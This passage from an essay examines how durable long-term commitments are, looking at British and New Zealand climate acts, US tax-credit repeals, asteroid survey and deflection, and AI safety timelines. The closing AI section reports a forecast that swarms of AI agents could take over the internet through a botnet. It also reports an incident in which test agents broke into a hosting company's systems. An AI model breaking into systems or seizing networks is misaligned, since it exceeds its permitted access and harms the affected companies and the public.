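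The court did not choose the policies, and the act sets no fine for missing a budget. A claimant can make a government admit that its plan is unlikely to work, which may be embarrassing, but a determined government can then write a more careful plan that imposes little on voters until after the next election.

### How New Zealand's act works

New Zealand copied much of this design in 2019, with the support of both main parties. According to government documents for the bill, the new Climate Change Commission would "help keep successive governments on track". The law required net emissions of carbon dioxide and other long-lived gases to reach zero by 2050, and methane from animals and waste to fall by 24% to 47% from its 2017 level by the same year. As in Britain, five-year budgets set interim limits.

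New Zealand's Parliament gave the courts even less to enforce than Britain's did. Sections 5ZM and 5ZN of the *Climate Change Response (Zero Carbon) Amendment Act 2019* let a court declare that the country has missed a target and award costs. The minister must then tell Parliament how the government will respond. Officials making other decisions may take the targets into account but do not have to.

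The provision on emissions trading had more force. Under New Zealand's scheme, the government limits the supply of permits, and companies must hand in permits to cover their emissions. The law required ministers to set those limits in line with the carbon budgets, the 2050 target and the country's pledge under the Paris Agreement. When campaigners sued over one set of limits, the minister admitted that he had not considered these commitments properly and joined the campaigners in asking the court for orders, according to Simpson Grierson's *Climate Change*.

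### Britain since the repeal pledge

The House of Commons passed the British act by 463 votes to three. It has survived two changes of governing party, but the parties no longer agree on it. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won a majority. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) disputes the factual claims in her pledge. Reform UK, the populist party led by Nigel Farage, also opposes the 2050 target.

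The act was still in force in late 2026. The Conservative MP Andrew Bowie had planned to ask the Commons at the end of that summer to abolish the act and the committee, but his party dropped the plan the night before. The Liberal Democrat MP Pippa Heylings, in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, acknowledges that the reason may have been procedural. Bowie had just joined the opposition's front bench, and only backbenchers can use that type of bill.

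So the act has survived mainly because its opponents are out of office, and nobody yet knows whether it could withstand a government that wanted to repeal it. The House of Lords could delay a repeal, but by convention it does not block a measure that the winning party promised in its manifesto.

A credible threat of repeal can deter investment before any election, because someone deciding in 2026 whether to build a heat pump factory has to consider who will govern in the 2030s. The size of this effect in Britain is uncertain, but *Institutions and Climate Change* (Campos, Ginefra and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for American electricity companies. These companies fear that regulators will cut their returns once they have invested. According to the estimate, their capital stock would eventually be 59% larger if regulators could credibly promise not to.

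The Labour government supports the act but has been weakening the policies meant to meet its carbon budgets, which it can do without amending the law. The Irish Times' *Cop out?* (2026) describes cuts of about £3 billion to the energy department's spending, partly to pay for defence, and £700 million less for carbon capture. Ministers had also approved a North Sea gasfield and were reportedly preparing to lower the target for 80% of new cars sold in 2030 to be electric.

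Voters' priorities help to explain the retreat. In an August Ipsos poll cited by AFP, 74% of Britons said they were concerned about climate change. Yet in November only 17% told YouGov that the environment was among the top issues facing the country, while 54% named the economy. The 74% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much support a government would lose by cutting a heat pump subsidy.

### New Zealand's changes to its targets and watchdog

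New Zealand offers a better test, because a government that wanted to loosen the law was in office. The New Zealand Parliament's *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* (2025) reduced the methane target for 2050 from 24–47% to 14–24%. Ministers introduced the bill on 8 December 2025, and it passed all its readings the next day, which left no time for the public to comment. The act also:

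- removed the Paris pledge from the things that ministers must follow when they set limits for emissions trading, a duty that campaigners had already used in court;
- gave ministers until 2027, instead of 2025, to set the budget for 2036 to 2040;
- added effects on domestic food production to the matters that the commission and ministers must consider when they advise on or set budgets.

The watchdog had instead recommended stronger targets for methane and for long-lived gases, and it warned that the effects of climate change were arriving sooner and more severely than expected. The government rejected all its recommendations to strengthen the targets, Newton reports in *Government rejects all of Climate Change Commission’s emissions target recommendations*. Ministers met their legal duty to reply within 12 months and explain any departure from the advice, but such a duty works only if ministers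 find it uncomfortable to explain themselves.

The government had also put a different question to different experts. Under the coalition agreement between the National Party and the smaller ACT party, officials set up a panel of scientists to review the methane target against the principle of "no additional warming", according to the Ministry for the Environment's *Government response to the Climate Change Commission 2050 target review*. The panel may have answered that question well, but ministers had chosen the principle, and that choice largely determines the result.

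Methane stays in the air for only about 12 years, so a herd that emits the same amount every year keeps the temperature roughly steady, and one whose emissions fall slightly adds no further warming. Under the principle of adding no further warming, later generations still inherit the warming that New Zealand's animals were already causing, which a deeper cut would have reduced. But a future government can reverse most of that warming within a few decades by cutting methane, which it cannot do with carbon dioxide. If a government was going to relax one of the two targets, relaxing the methane target was less harmful to distant generations.

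The net zero target for long-lived gases survived, as did the 2030 methane target, the budgets and the commission. Cheap clean power may be part of the reason, since a country with 93% renewable electricity has less to gain from abandoning a carbon dioxide target than from sparing its farmers. Farmers also matter to the governing parties, so technology is not the only explanation.

A second bill, introduced on 15 July 2026, would reduce the commission's role. The commission would no longer have to advise on policy before ministers write each emissions reduction plan, or consult the public on its advice about budgets. The government would have until the end of the calendar year, instead of three months, to answer the commission's annual monitoring report. The Ministry for the Environment's *About the amendment Bill* presents these as efficiency measures that keep the core of the law, and notes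 that the minister could still ask for advice. When the government announced most of the changes, the climate minister, Simon Watts, said in the National Party's *Improving New Zealand’s climate change act* (2025) that they "do not lower our ambition". The climatologist James Renwick told RNZ (2025) that dropping the advice on plans removes one of the basic reasons for having a commission.

Perez expected this sort of interference to be politically damaging because the watchdogs are respected. After the commission and others objected to setting emissions trading limits every two years instead of annually, the government said in August 2026 that it would drop the idea, but it went ahead with reducing the commission's own role.

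Before the November 2026 election, ACT campaigned to repeal the 2019 act, scrap the net zero target and abolish the commission, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Act unveils plan to scrap net zero target*. The right-wing governing parties won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of the majority that would have let them govern without Opportunity, a new centrist party that held the balance of power with seven seats, according to AP's *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election* (2026). Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, wanted any coalition to stay in the Paris Agreement and keep the commission. News Wire's *Opportunity says the status quo on climate would meet its coalition bottom* (2026) quotes her as saying that this was "largely about preserving the status quo".

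### The American reversals

The United States had no climate act like Britain's. Its main climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, relied on tax credits for clean energy, electric cars and factories. The Senate passed it by 51 votes to 50 with no Republican support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate passed a tax and spending bill by the same margin that ended many of the credits early, and President Trump signed it three days later.

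Under the new law, Public Law 119-21, credits for electric cars ended at the end of September 2025 instead of 2032. Wind and solar projects can claim credits only if construction began by 4 July 2026 or they enter service by the end of 2027. Battery, nuclear and geothermal projects that start construction by the end of 2033 still get full credits, subject to new restrictions on foreign suppliers. The credit for carbon capture also remains.

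The jobs that the 2022 law created in places that voted Republican were supposed to protect it from repeal, and much of the investment did go there. In March 2025, 21 Republican members of the House asked their leaders to preserve the credits, but almost all of them later voted for the law that ended the credits. Their party's tax cuts mattered more to them, and ending the credits provided roughly half a trillion dollars over ten years to help pay for those cuts. In the earlier model's terms, the subsidies created a group that would lose from repeal, but they also increased what a government would gain from it.

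The beneficiaries still had some effect. Senators from states with large wind industries secured the 12-month window for starting construction, which the House version had not allowed. Technologies with Republican supporters also tended to keep their credits longest. Creating beneficiaries helps a policy most if the next government cares about those particular beneficiaries.

The repeal also left in place what the credits had already paid for. A solar farm that opened in 2024 can sell cheap power whatever Congress does. Developers planned to add about 86 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2026, nearly four fifths of it solar and batteries, although some were hurrying to meet the deadline.

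Leaving the Paris Agreement was easier still. President Obama had joined in 2016 without asking the Senate for the two-thirds vote that a formal treaty needs, so his successors could leave on their own authority. President Trump ordered the second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025. Article 28 of the agreement requires a year's notice but imposes no penalty for leaving, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

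### Whether climate laws cut emissions and last

Comparing countries with and without climate laws is a bad way to measure the laws' effect, because countries more willing to cut emissions pass stronger laws. Suppose a willing country would cut its emissions by 3% a year without a law, an unwilling one would cut them by 1%, and a law adds half a percentage point. If only the willing country passes a law, its emissions fall by 3.5% a year. That is 2.5 points more than in the unwilling country, or five times the law's true effect.

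Studies that follow the same countries over time avoid part of this problem, and their estimates are modest. A 2020 study by Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser, cited by Campos and colleagues, found that each additional climate law lowers emissions per unit of national income by 0.78% at first and by 1.79% in the long run. Ten such laws would together reduce that ratio by about 16% in the long run. By comparison, Campos and colleagues say the world needs to cut emissions by around 7% every year. Even the study's estimates may include the effects of other policies, since a government that passes a climate act often raises fuel taxes or subsidises wind farms at about the same time.

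Who carries out the law also seems to matter. A study of 169 countries between 2000 and 2021 estimated the effect of climate ministries from differences in when governments created them. It found that a new ministry reduced emissions by a cumulative 1.06 tonnes per person after five years, but that the effect was indistinguishable from zero in countries without capable civil services. Campos and colleagues say that Ireland and Finland got different results when they imitated the British act, partly because they differed in their ability to monitor and enforce it.

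The review's most encouraging figure on durability is that 81% of the climate instruments the European Union has adopted since 1992 remain in force. The EU has often kept its long-term targets while replacing the measures used to pursue them. However, remaining in force is a low standard. New Zealand's 2019 act would also meet it, even though the act's methane target has been cut by almost half.

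The oil shocks of the 1970s provide a cleaner test of whether policies last, because they put similar pressure on many governments at once. Countries with proportional representation and strong welfare states kept their high fuel taxes, while countries whose voting systems usually give one party a majority let theirs fall by 20% to 40% in real terms over the next decade. Proportional representation protected the taxes only where trade unions supported climate policy or stayed neutral.

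German consumers paid about €7 billion a year to support renewable energy without the government reversing the policy, while Britain cut its subsidies when they cost about £1 billion. When the German government tried to reduce payments in 2012, the upper house blocked it, because states with renewable energy jobs had votes there. But the power to block can protect polluters too. German unions and companies won €40 billion and a 2038 deadline for giving up coal, whereas Britain closed its coal plants quickly after 2015, partly because its coal industry had little power left to stop it.

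### What made reversal costly

Legal form does little to explain which laws survived in these three countries. A simple majority could change the law in all of them, and New Zealand's parliament did so in two days. Legal form mattered more for the Paris Agreement, because one person could decide to leave it. A constitutional duty might have made a difference, as it did in the German climate case of 2021, but neither Britain nor New Zealand has a single entrenched constitution that could contain one.

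Support from more than one large party fits the evidence best. The American credits never had it and lasted less than three years in their original form. New Zealand's National Party voted for the 2019 act. In government, it later weakened the law but kept the net zero target and the commission, which its partner ACT wanted to abolish. In Britain, the act was safe while both main parties supported it. Three countries are too few to prove the point, and politicians may agree more readily on laws that require little of them. Agreement can also end, as it has with the Conservatives in Britain, so a 40-year commitment cannot rely on it alone.

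The watchdogs have made it easier to see when governments retreat from their climate commitments, but retreating still does those governments little political damage. New Zealand's government rejected its commission's advice even though the public could find out. A watchdog is more useful when voters are already close to punishing a government, or when a small party can make keeping the watchdog a condition of joining a coalition.

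Industries and voters with something to lose were more effective, though they tended to defend their own part of a policy rather than the target itself. An American battery company has no particular reason to defend the credit for electric cars, and a British wind farm with a contract for its power may not need the Climate Change Act. Anyone designing such a law should therefore ask which groups would lose money if a later government dropped the target, and whether the party most likely to drop it depends on their votes. Equipment that is already built and cheap to run needs the least political protection.

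## Applying the tests to asteroid impact

Asteroid impact is the weakest of Perez's three examples. His post for Verfassungsblog describes a generation that leaves its successors to bear risks it has created, but no generation created the risk from asteroids. People who refuse to pay for protection may also be hit, because an impact is about as likely this year as in any later one. On the five-question test, both facts count against a strong incentive to defer paying.

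### How often asteroids hit

The impact intervals in the table are rough averages that NASA published in 2023. The chances assume that impacts come at random.

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Chance in an 80-year life | Share found | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 metres | 100 years | 55% | Under 1% | Injuries and broken buildings |
| 50 metres | 1,000 years | 8% | A few per cent | A destroyed city, if it hits one |
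| 140 metres | 20,000 years | 0.4% | About 45% | A devastated region |
| 1 kilometre | 700,000 years | 0.01% | About 95% | Worldwide crop failures |
| 10 kilometres | 100 million years | About one in a million | Probably all | Mass extinction |

Astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids that could end a civilisation, so the search now concentrates on those of 140 metres and over. NASA estimated that 45% of these had been found by April 2025 (NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy*, 2025). Smaller objects often arrive without warning. An 18-metre asteroid exploded near Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people. In 2019 astronomers discovered an asteroid of 60 to 130 metres on the day it passed inside the Moon's orbit, and the next year they found one of 50 to 200 metres only after it had passed.

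### What the living get for their money

A catalogue of asteroid orbits protects the people who pay for it as well as their successors. Let *q* be the chance that a catalogued asteroid would hit during one generation's lifetime, *D* the loss that a warning would prevent, and *C* the cost of the catalogue. A generation that cares only about itself will pay if *qD* > *C*. If the catalogue serves *n* generations, together they gain if *nqD* > *C*. The living are therefore tempted to leave a worthwhile catalogue unmade only if *C* lies between *qD* and *nqD*.

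NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope to find these asteroids, for about $1.6 billion. It should help raise the share found from 45% to 90%. The 140-metre asteroids it would find hit Earth about once in 44,000 years, so the chance of such an impact over 50 years is about 0.11%. If the impact devastated 10,000 square kilometres, it would kill 160,000 people on average, since Earth has about 16 people per square kilometre of surface, including the sea. If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the expected benefit over 50 years is about $1.8 billion.

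On these assumptions, the benefits to people now alive slightly exceed the costs, even without counting anyone born later. The estimate overstates the benefits by assuming that a warning would save everybody, but it leaves out larger asteroids and damage to property. It could easily be five times too high or too low.

A country that pays alone does much worse. The United States has about 4.5% of the world's people, so it would get only about $80 million of the benefit for the $1.6 billion it spends. So there is a stronger case for leaving the job to another country than to another generation. Still, the cost is less than $5 per American, and a rich country may decide that this is too little to argue about.

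Refusing to fund the search also harms successors less than polluting does. Burning coal leaves the next generation with a hotter world, but neglecting the search leaves it with the same yearly risk and the same choice that its predecessors had. The exception is an asteroid that will hit soon after the next generation takes over, because the earlier neglect leaves too little time to stop it.

### Why an early push is easier

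Lead time matters because a small change in an asteroid's speed has a growing effect on its position. Suppose a spacecraft pushes an asteroid forwards, raising its speed *v* by a small amount Δ*v*. The asteroid moves onto a slightly larger orbit, and each trip round the Sun takes longer by a fraction 3Δ*v*/*v*. After a time *t*, it has fallen behind its old position by

*v* × (3Δ*v*/*v*) × *t* = 3Δ*v* × *t*.

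To shift it by one Earth radius *R*, which is 6,371 kilometres, the push must be about

Δ*v* = *R* / 3*t*.

That is 6.7 centimetres per second with one year to go, 6.7 millimetres with ten years and 0.67 millimetres with a hundred.

The formula assumes a nearly circular orbit and a push along the direction of travel, and it is unreliable when the asteroid has completed less than about one orbit since the push. It also ignores the Earth's gravity, which pulls in objects that would otherwise narrowly miss. This makes the Earth's effective radius about a quarter larger for an asteroid approaching at 15 kilometres per second, and more than twice as large for one approaching at 6 kilometres per second. An earlier close pass by a planet can help the defenders by magnifying the effect of a tiny push.

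The asteroid's course starts to change only when the spacecraft reaches it. If astronomers give ten years' warning and engineers need five to build the spacecraft and get it there, the necessary change in the asteroid's speed doubles to 1.3 centimetres per second.

### What DART did and what Hera has found

NASA tested the method in September 2022, when it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. DART weighed about half a tonne and was travelling at 6.1 kilometres per second. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos, and the crash cut this by 33 minutes, according to Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success.

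Astronomers estimated that the crash changed the asteroid's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. Most of the push came from rubble that flew off the surface, as exhaust pushes a rocket. By the formula above, the same push would move a similar asteroid by one Earth radius in about 25 years. The table extends the calculation to other lead times and to Bennu, an asteroid about 490 metres across with roughly 17 times the mass of Dimorphos.

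| Time between push and impact | Push needed | DART-sized hits on an asteroid like Dimorphos | DART-sized hits on Bennu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.7 cm per second | 25 | More than 400 |
| 10 years | 6.7 mm per second | 3 | About 40 |
| 100 years | 0.67 mm per second | 1 | 4 or 5 |

The Bennu column assumes that Bennu would respond to a hit as Dimorphos did. A 2018 American study gave much less hopeful estimates, finding that deflecting Bennu would take 34 to 53 heavy rockets with ten years to go, or 7 to 11 with 25 years to go, each carrying an impactor of nearly nine tonnes.

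The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft went to Didymos partly to narrow this uncertainty. Its team presented the first findings on 25 November 2026. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that the side of Dimorphos that DART hit is now flat, with a crater as wide as the asteroid. Dimorphos is tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across are circling the two asteroids. Hera was 25 to 30 kilometres away and due to move in to about 13 kilometres in December. In January 2027 it is due to release two small satellites, one of which will use radar to look inside an asteroid for the first time.

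The most useful measurement will be the mass of Dimorphos, which scientists need to work out how much of the push came from the rubble. Even with that measurement, they will have tested only one asteroid. A solid lump of iron would throw off less rubble than a loose pile of stones, so the same spacecraft would move it less.

Hera also arrived four years after the crash. European governments had considered sending an earlier spacecraft to observe the crash, but in 2016 they did not provide enough money.

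### The case for waiting

The asteroids Bennu and 1950 DA come closest to true cases of deferral, because any impact would fall on people not yet born. A NASA-led study in 2021 put Bennu's chance of hitting the Earth by 2300 at 1 in 1,750. The most likely date was 24 September 2182, with a 1 in 2,700 chance. By 2025, NASA estimated a 1 in 2,600 chance that 1950 DA, which is about 1.3 kilometres across, will hit in March 2880.

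The lead-time formula applies only to an asteroid known to be on course to hit the Earth, so it doesn't justify pushing either of them now. Bennu's odds of hitting in 2182 are 1 in 2,700, and its possible positions then stretch over a region thousands of times as wide as the Earth. A push that moved Bennu by one Earth radius would shift that whole region slightly and leave the odds about the same, and it might even turn a miss into a hit.

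Waiting would be sensible even if a push today were certain to work. Suppose a push costs 10 now and 100 once astronomers are sure that Bennu will hit Earth. The chance of an impact is about 1 in 2,700, so the expected cost of waiting is 100/2,700, or about 0.04. Later spacecraft may also be better.

This assumes that successors will act if they have to. Suppose an impact would cause a loss of 100,000 and there is a 10% chance that nobody would act. Waiting then adds an expected loss of 100,000 × 0.1 / 2,700, or about 3.7, which is still less than 10. The chance of inaction would have to exceed about 27% before an immediate push was better. A government that distrusted its successors that much would probably do better to spend the money making them more likely to keep watching.

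Deflecting the asteroid Bennu has a practical deadline of 2135, when it will pass the Earth at roughly half the distance of the Moon. It could hit the Earth in 2182 only if, during that pass, it went through a gap a few kilometres wide, which astronomers call a keyhole. Steering it clear of the keyhole beforehand would take a push hundreds of times smaller than steering it clear of the Earth afterwards. So the people of the 2120s will need good measurements of Bennu's orbit and a spacecraft they can send. About 22 five-year governments will serve before 2135, and most will only need to keep the records and observe Bennu occasionally.

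1950 DA is far less urgent because its possible impact is in 2880, 854 years from 2026. Dealing with it doesn't require binding governments for all that time, which would be impossible anyway. The odds of impact depend on how sunlight warms the asteroid, because the heat it gives off produces a very faint thrust. Better measurements have already moved the estimate from 1 in 8,300 in 2015 to today's figure.

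### How discounting affects asteroid defence

People may neglect these dangers simply because the victims are far away in time. Gottlieb (2022), in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, argues that this is one of two psychological obstacles to reducing the risk of human extinction. The other is buck-passing, the wish to leave the problem to the next generation. He writes about space colonies, which could preserve humanity if a disaster struck the Earth, but he presents both obstacles as general.

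Gottlieb cites surveys that asked people to weigh lives saved today against lives saved in the future. In one, respondents would give up 45 lives 100 years from now to save one today, and another found a ratio as high as 243 to 1. A third, which let people name their own figure instead of choosing between two programmes, found only about 3 to 1. He accepts that the wording affects the answers. The surveys support the claim that many people discount future lives, but the results vary too widely to support any particular rate.

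At the 5% a year that Gottlieb uses as an example, a life in 100 years counts for less than 1% of a life today, and a death in 2182 counts for about one two-thousandth. That would be enough to make people ignore Bennu. Discounting has much less effect on the value of searching for unknown asteroids, because the benefits begin almost at once. A constant yearly benefit that lasts forever is worth 20 times the yearly amount at 5%, and 100 times at 1%, so the higher rate cuts the value of a permanent catalogue to a fifth.

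The two projects also differ in how long they take. Gottlieb thinks a colony large enough to preserve humanity would take at least a century to build, so the people who paid for it would never see it finished. A survey lasting 10 to 12 years would protect most of the people who paid for it. His argument is persuasive for colonies, and perhaps for a push meant to help people in 2182, but it does not explain why governments have been slow to look for asteroids.

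### How the warning about 2024 YR4 changed

A telescope in Chile first detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. A month later, the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%. Two days after that, the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, sent its first formal warning to the UN's space office, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The chance rose to 3.1% in February, before further observations ruled out an impact in 2032.

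The estimated odds of an impact often rise before they fall to zero. If an asteroid's possible positions form a line 100 Earth widths long, and the Earth lies on it, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.1%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. The next observations will probably leave the Earth off the line.

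As the risk that 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth disappeared, a risk to the Moon remained, and by June 2025 it stood at 4.3%. The asteroid had by then become too faint for telescopes on the ground, and astronomers did not expect to see it again until 2028, but they found it with the James Webb Space Telescope in two brief sessions in February 2026. Discover Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032* (2026) reports that it will miss the Moon by 13,200 miles. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives its width as about 61 metres and reports that the Webb data rule out any impact on the Earth or Moon for at least 100 years.

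The system worked, but it will need to survive many episodes like this. If astronomers issue a warning whenever the chance reaches 1%, and keep watching until they are sure, most warnings will not be followed by an impact. Voters may see these warnings as mistakes and lose patience with the astronomers. A law requiring a deflection mission at 1% would lead to far more launches than necessary. A better law would require extra telescope time at 1% and leave the decision on a mission until the odds were much higher.

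Deciding late makes deflection harder. Astronomers found 2024 YR4 only eight years before its possible impact. If it had been on course to hit Earth and a spacecraft could have reached it five years ahead, it would have needed a push of about 1.3 centimetres per second. A hit like DART's might have given so small an asteroid a push of about 4 centimetres per second, if the asteroid did not break up. Eight years would have been far too few for one spacecraft to deflect an asteroid as large as Bennu.

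### Why NASA missed the 2005 goal

The best-known commitment to finding near-Earth asteroids is the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which the United States Congress passed in 2005. It required NASA to detect 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. Five years after that deadline, NASA had found half as many as the Act required.

No later government repealed the law, but Congress had set the target without providing the money to reach it. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it could not afford a new programme, and the National Research Council found in 2010 that no administration had requested new funds for the goal and Congress had provided none. In the earlier model's terms, a government lost almost nothing by ignoring the target, so even a small saving outweighed the loss.

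Dark asteroids and those in the direction of the Sun are also hard to see with ground-based telescopes. NEO Surveyor, which detects asteroids' heat from space, is meant to solve both problems. The NASA Office of Inspector General says that a shortage of funds forced NASA to revise its plans in 2022, which raised the estimated cost to taxpayers from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and moved the launch from 2026 to 2028. By the same calculation as before, the two-year delay creates a small risk, about 1 in 22,000, of an impact that the telescope would have detected in advance.

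The project has since gone better. The telescope's sunshade arrived ahead of schedule in May 2026, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026). NASA has promised a launch by June 2028, and the project's lead scientist, Amy Mainzer, told Congress in May 2025 that her team was aiming for late 2027. *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025) also reports her estimate that the telescope would reach the 90% goal within 10 to 12 years of starting work, which would be around 2038 to 2040, some two decades late. Without the telescope, NASA expects to need at least 30 years to reach the goal.

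The wider budget is less secure. GAO's *NASA* (2026), a yearly review by Congress's auditors, notes that the president's 2026 budget request would have cancelled 19 of NASA's 36 major projects. Congress kept the agency's funding roughly level, but the 2027 request again proposed a cut of more than 20%. NASA also lost nearly 22% of its civil servants in 2025. In May 2025, only one full-time civil servant ran its planetary defence office, with help from one contractor, and some older observatories that follow up new discoveries had put off repairs.

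Distrust of later governments seems a poor explanation for this neglect. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, six in ten Americans said that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. But voters tend to reward disaster relief more than preparation, and a politician who underfunds the search will almost certainly leave office before anyone notices the effect.

The telescope needs protection mainly until it is launched. An unfinished telescope is useless, but once the survey has begun, each asteroid orbit it records is useful even if funding later stops. Congress could therefore do a lot to protect the project by guaranteeing a few years' funding for construction. After launch, a government that switched the telescope off would save only its running costs. The catalogue would still need some upkeep, because small forces and close passes gradually make old predictions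 unreliable, and NASA generally assesses impact risks only about a century ahead.

Other sciences can help to fund the telescopes used for planetary defence. This approach suits telescopes better than space colonies. Gottlieb doubts that the promise of other benefits will get colonies built, because mining the Moon, for instance, doesn't require one. Webb was designed to study distant galaxies, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* explains, yet it settled whether the asteroid would hit the Moon. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile surveys the sky for many kinds of astronomy and will find huge numbers of asteroids in the process. A government that cared nothing for planetary defence might still keep such an instrument running.

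But astronomers will then compete for time on Webb. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) describes a test case of a 10-metre asteroid on the same path as 2024 YR4. In that case, Webb could have ruled out an Earth impact before the asteroid faded from view, but telescopes on the ground could not. With hundreds of thousands of asteroid discoveries on the way, Webb could receive many more requests to rule out impacts.

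### Whom international bodies can bind

The warning network has a partner called the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies discuss how to deflect an asteroid. Its guidelines call for it to start planning missions when an object larger than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. The group can compare options and recommend one, but it cannot order an agency to build a spacecraft or a government to pay for one. The warning network cannot compel anyone either.

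The UN Security Council can bind states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. A country with a large space programme could act without the Council's approval. If its mission only partly succeeded, the asteroid might hit a different country than it otherwise would have, and the launching state could face claims for the damage under a 1972 treaty on space objects. Lawyers could dispute for years whether that treaty covers an asteroid that a spacecraft has deflected.

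In practice, cooperation depends on agencies choosing to pay. Germany provided about €130 million for Hera, roughly 37% of its funding. Europe and Japan are preparing another mission, Ramses, to study the asteroid Apophis when it passes about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth on 13 April 2029. NASA had also planned to send an existing spacecraft to Apophis, but the 2026 budget request proposed ending that mission. Because the date of the flyby is fixed, these projects have a firmer deadline than any treaty could set.

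### The danger of being able to deflect asteroids

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a standing ability to deflect asteroids could be more dangerous than the asteroids. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth may be able to push one towards it, and many more asteroids pass nearby than hit. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits about once in 700,000 years, so even a perfect defence would do more harm than good if the chance of somebody misusing it to cause a similar impact were above 1 in 700,000 a year. Given the record of the 20th century, Sagan and Ostro did not think anyone could promise that the chance would be that low.

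Supporters of the technology answer that it would make a very poor weapon. Protecting Earth only requires making the asteroid miss, in any direction, whereas an attacker has to hit a small target years later. To hit Earth, an asteroid that would otherwise pass at ten times the Moon's distance must be moved by about 600 Earth radii. Doing that ten years ahead means changing its velocity by about 4 metres per second, which would take some 1,500 impacts like DART's on an asteroid the size of Dimorphos. Other countries would have years to notice and push it back, and a state that wanted to destroy a city could do so in half an hour with a nuclear missile.

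These replies are convincing for most asteroids and most governments. They are weaker for an asteroid that will pass very close to Earth, as Apophis will, or go near a keyhole, because a small push might then be enough to cause an impact. They also depend on the attacker wanting to win a war, while Sagan and Ostro were thinking of fanatics and mistakes as well.

Their own advice was to find the asteroids first and build a deflection system only when one was needed. Waiting to build leaves less time to deflect the asteroid. If building and sending a spacecraft takes five years, a 50-year warning leaves 45 years, and the necessary push rises by only about 11%, whereas with a ten-year warning it doubles. A good catalogue therefore makes it much safer to do without a standing defence, but it helps little against comets from the outer solar system, which astronomers may discover only a year or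 two before they arrive.

A standing defence might not last in any case. Robert Park and two colleagues argued this in 1994, citing an American missile defence base near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The day after the base became fully operational in 1975, the House of Representatives voted to shut it down. Asteroid interceptors would probably go much longer without a target than missile interceptors, and each new government would see them mainly as an expense. A telescope at least produces results every year to justify its budget.

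## Applying the tests to AI safety

Whether AI safety is a cross-generational dilemma depends mainly on when severe harm would occur. If it occurs within a few years, it will fall on people now alive, including those who took the risk. If it occurs late in the century, many of the victims have not been born yet, and people alive today could gain by leaving the safety work to them. Forecasters' estimates of when the most capable systems will exist differ by more than 20 years.

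### When the systems might arrive

The nearer dates come from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. In July 2026 users expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028, meaning a single system that does well on tests such as a school maths exam and an old video game. They expected the first "general" system in October 2032. A general system must also pass robotics tests and get through a two-hour conversation with people trying to catch it out, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how societies could prepare for very rapid technical change. In February 2025 the forecast for that system was mid-2030, so the expected date is now about two years later.

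The Forecasting Research Institute set a higher bar in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requiring AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. Assuming the panel did agree, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) in 2047. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

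The table shows how many new US presidential terms will have begun by each date. The last column gives the chance that a safety policy survives all of them if its continuation probability is 0.8.

| System | Expected date | New terms by then | Chance that the policy survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | August 2028 | None | No handover yet |
| Metaculus, "general" | October 2032 | 1 | 80% |
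| Better than top professionals, superforecasters | 2047 | 5 | 33% |
| Better than top professionals, experts | 2050 | 6 | 26% |

These dates are for capabilities, and severe harm could come before or after them. One of the few public forecasts of harm is in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), by the head of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He extrapolated from a single incident in July 2026, when agents belonging to his rival OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

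If he is roughly right, the conflict is among people alive today. Suppose a company would gain 10 units by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of doing 5,000 units of harm, and its owners would bear a fiftieth of that harm. The expected harm is 50, but the owners' share is only 1, so they release the model. Similarly, a minister who leaves regulation to the next government avoids a fight with the industry, while her voters bear the risk in the meantime.

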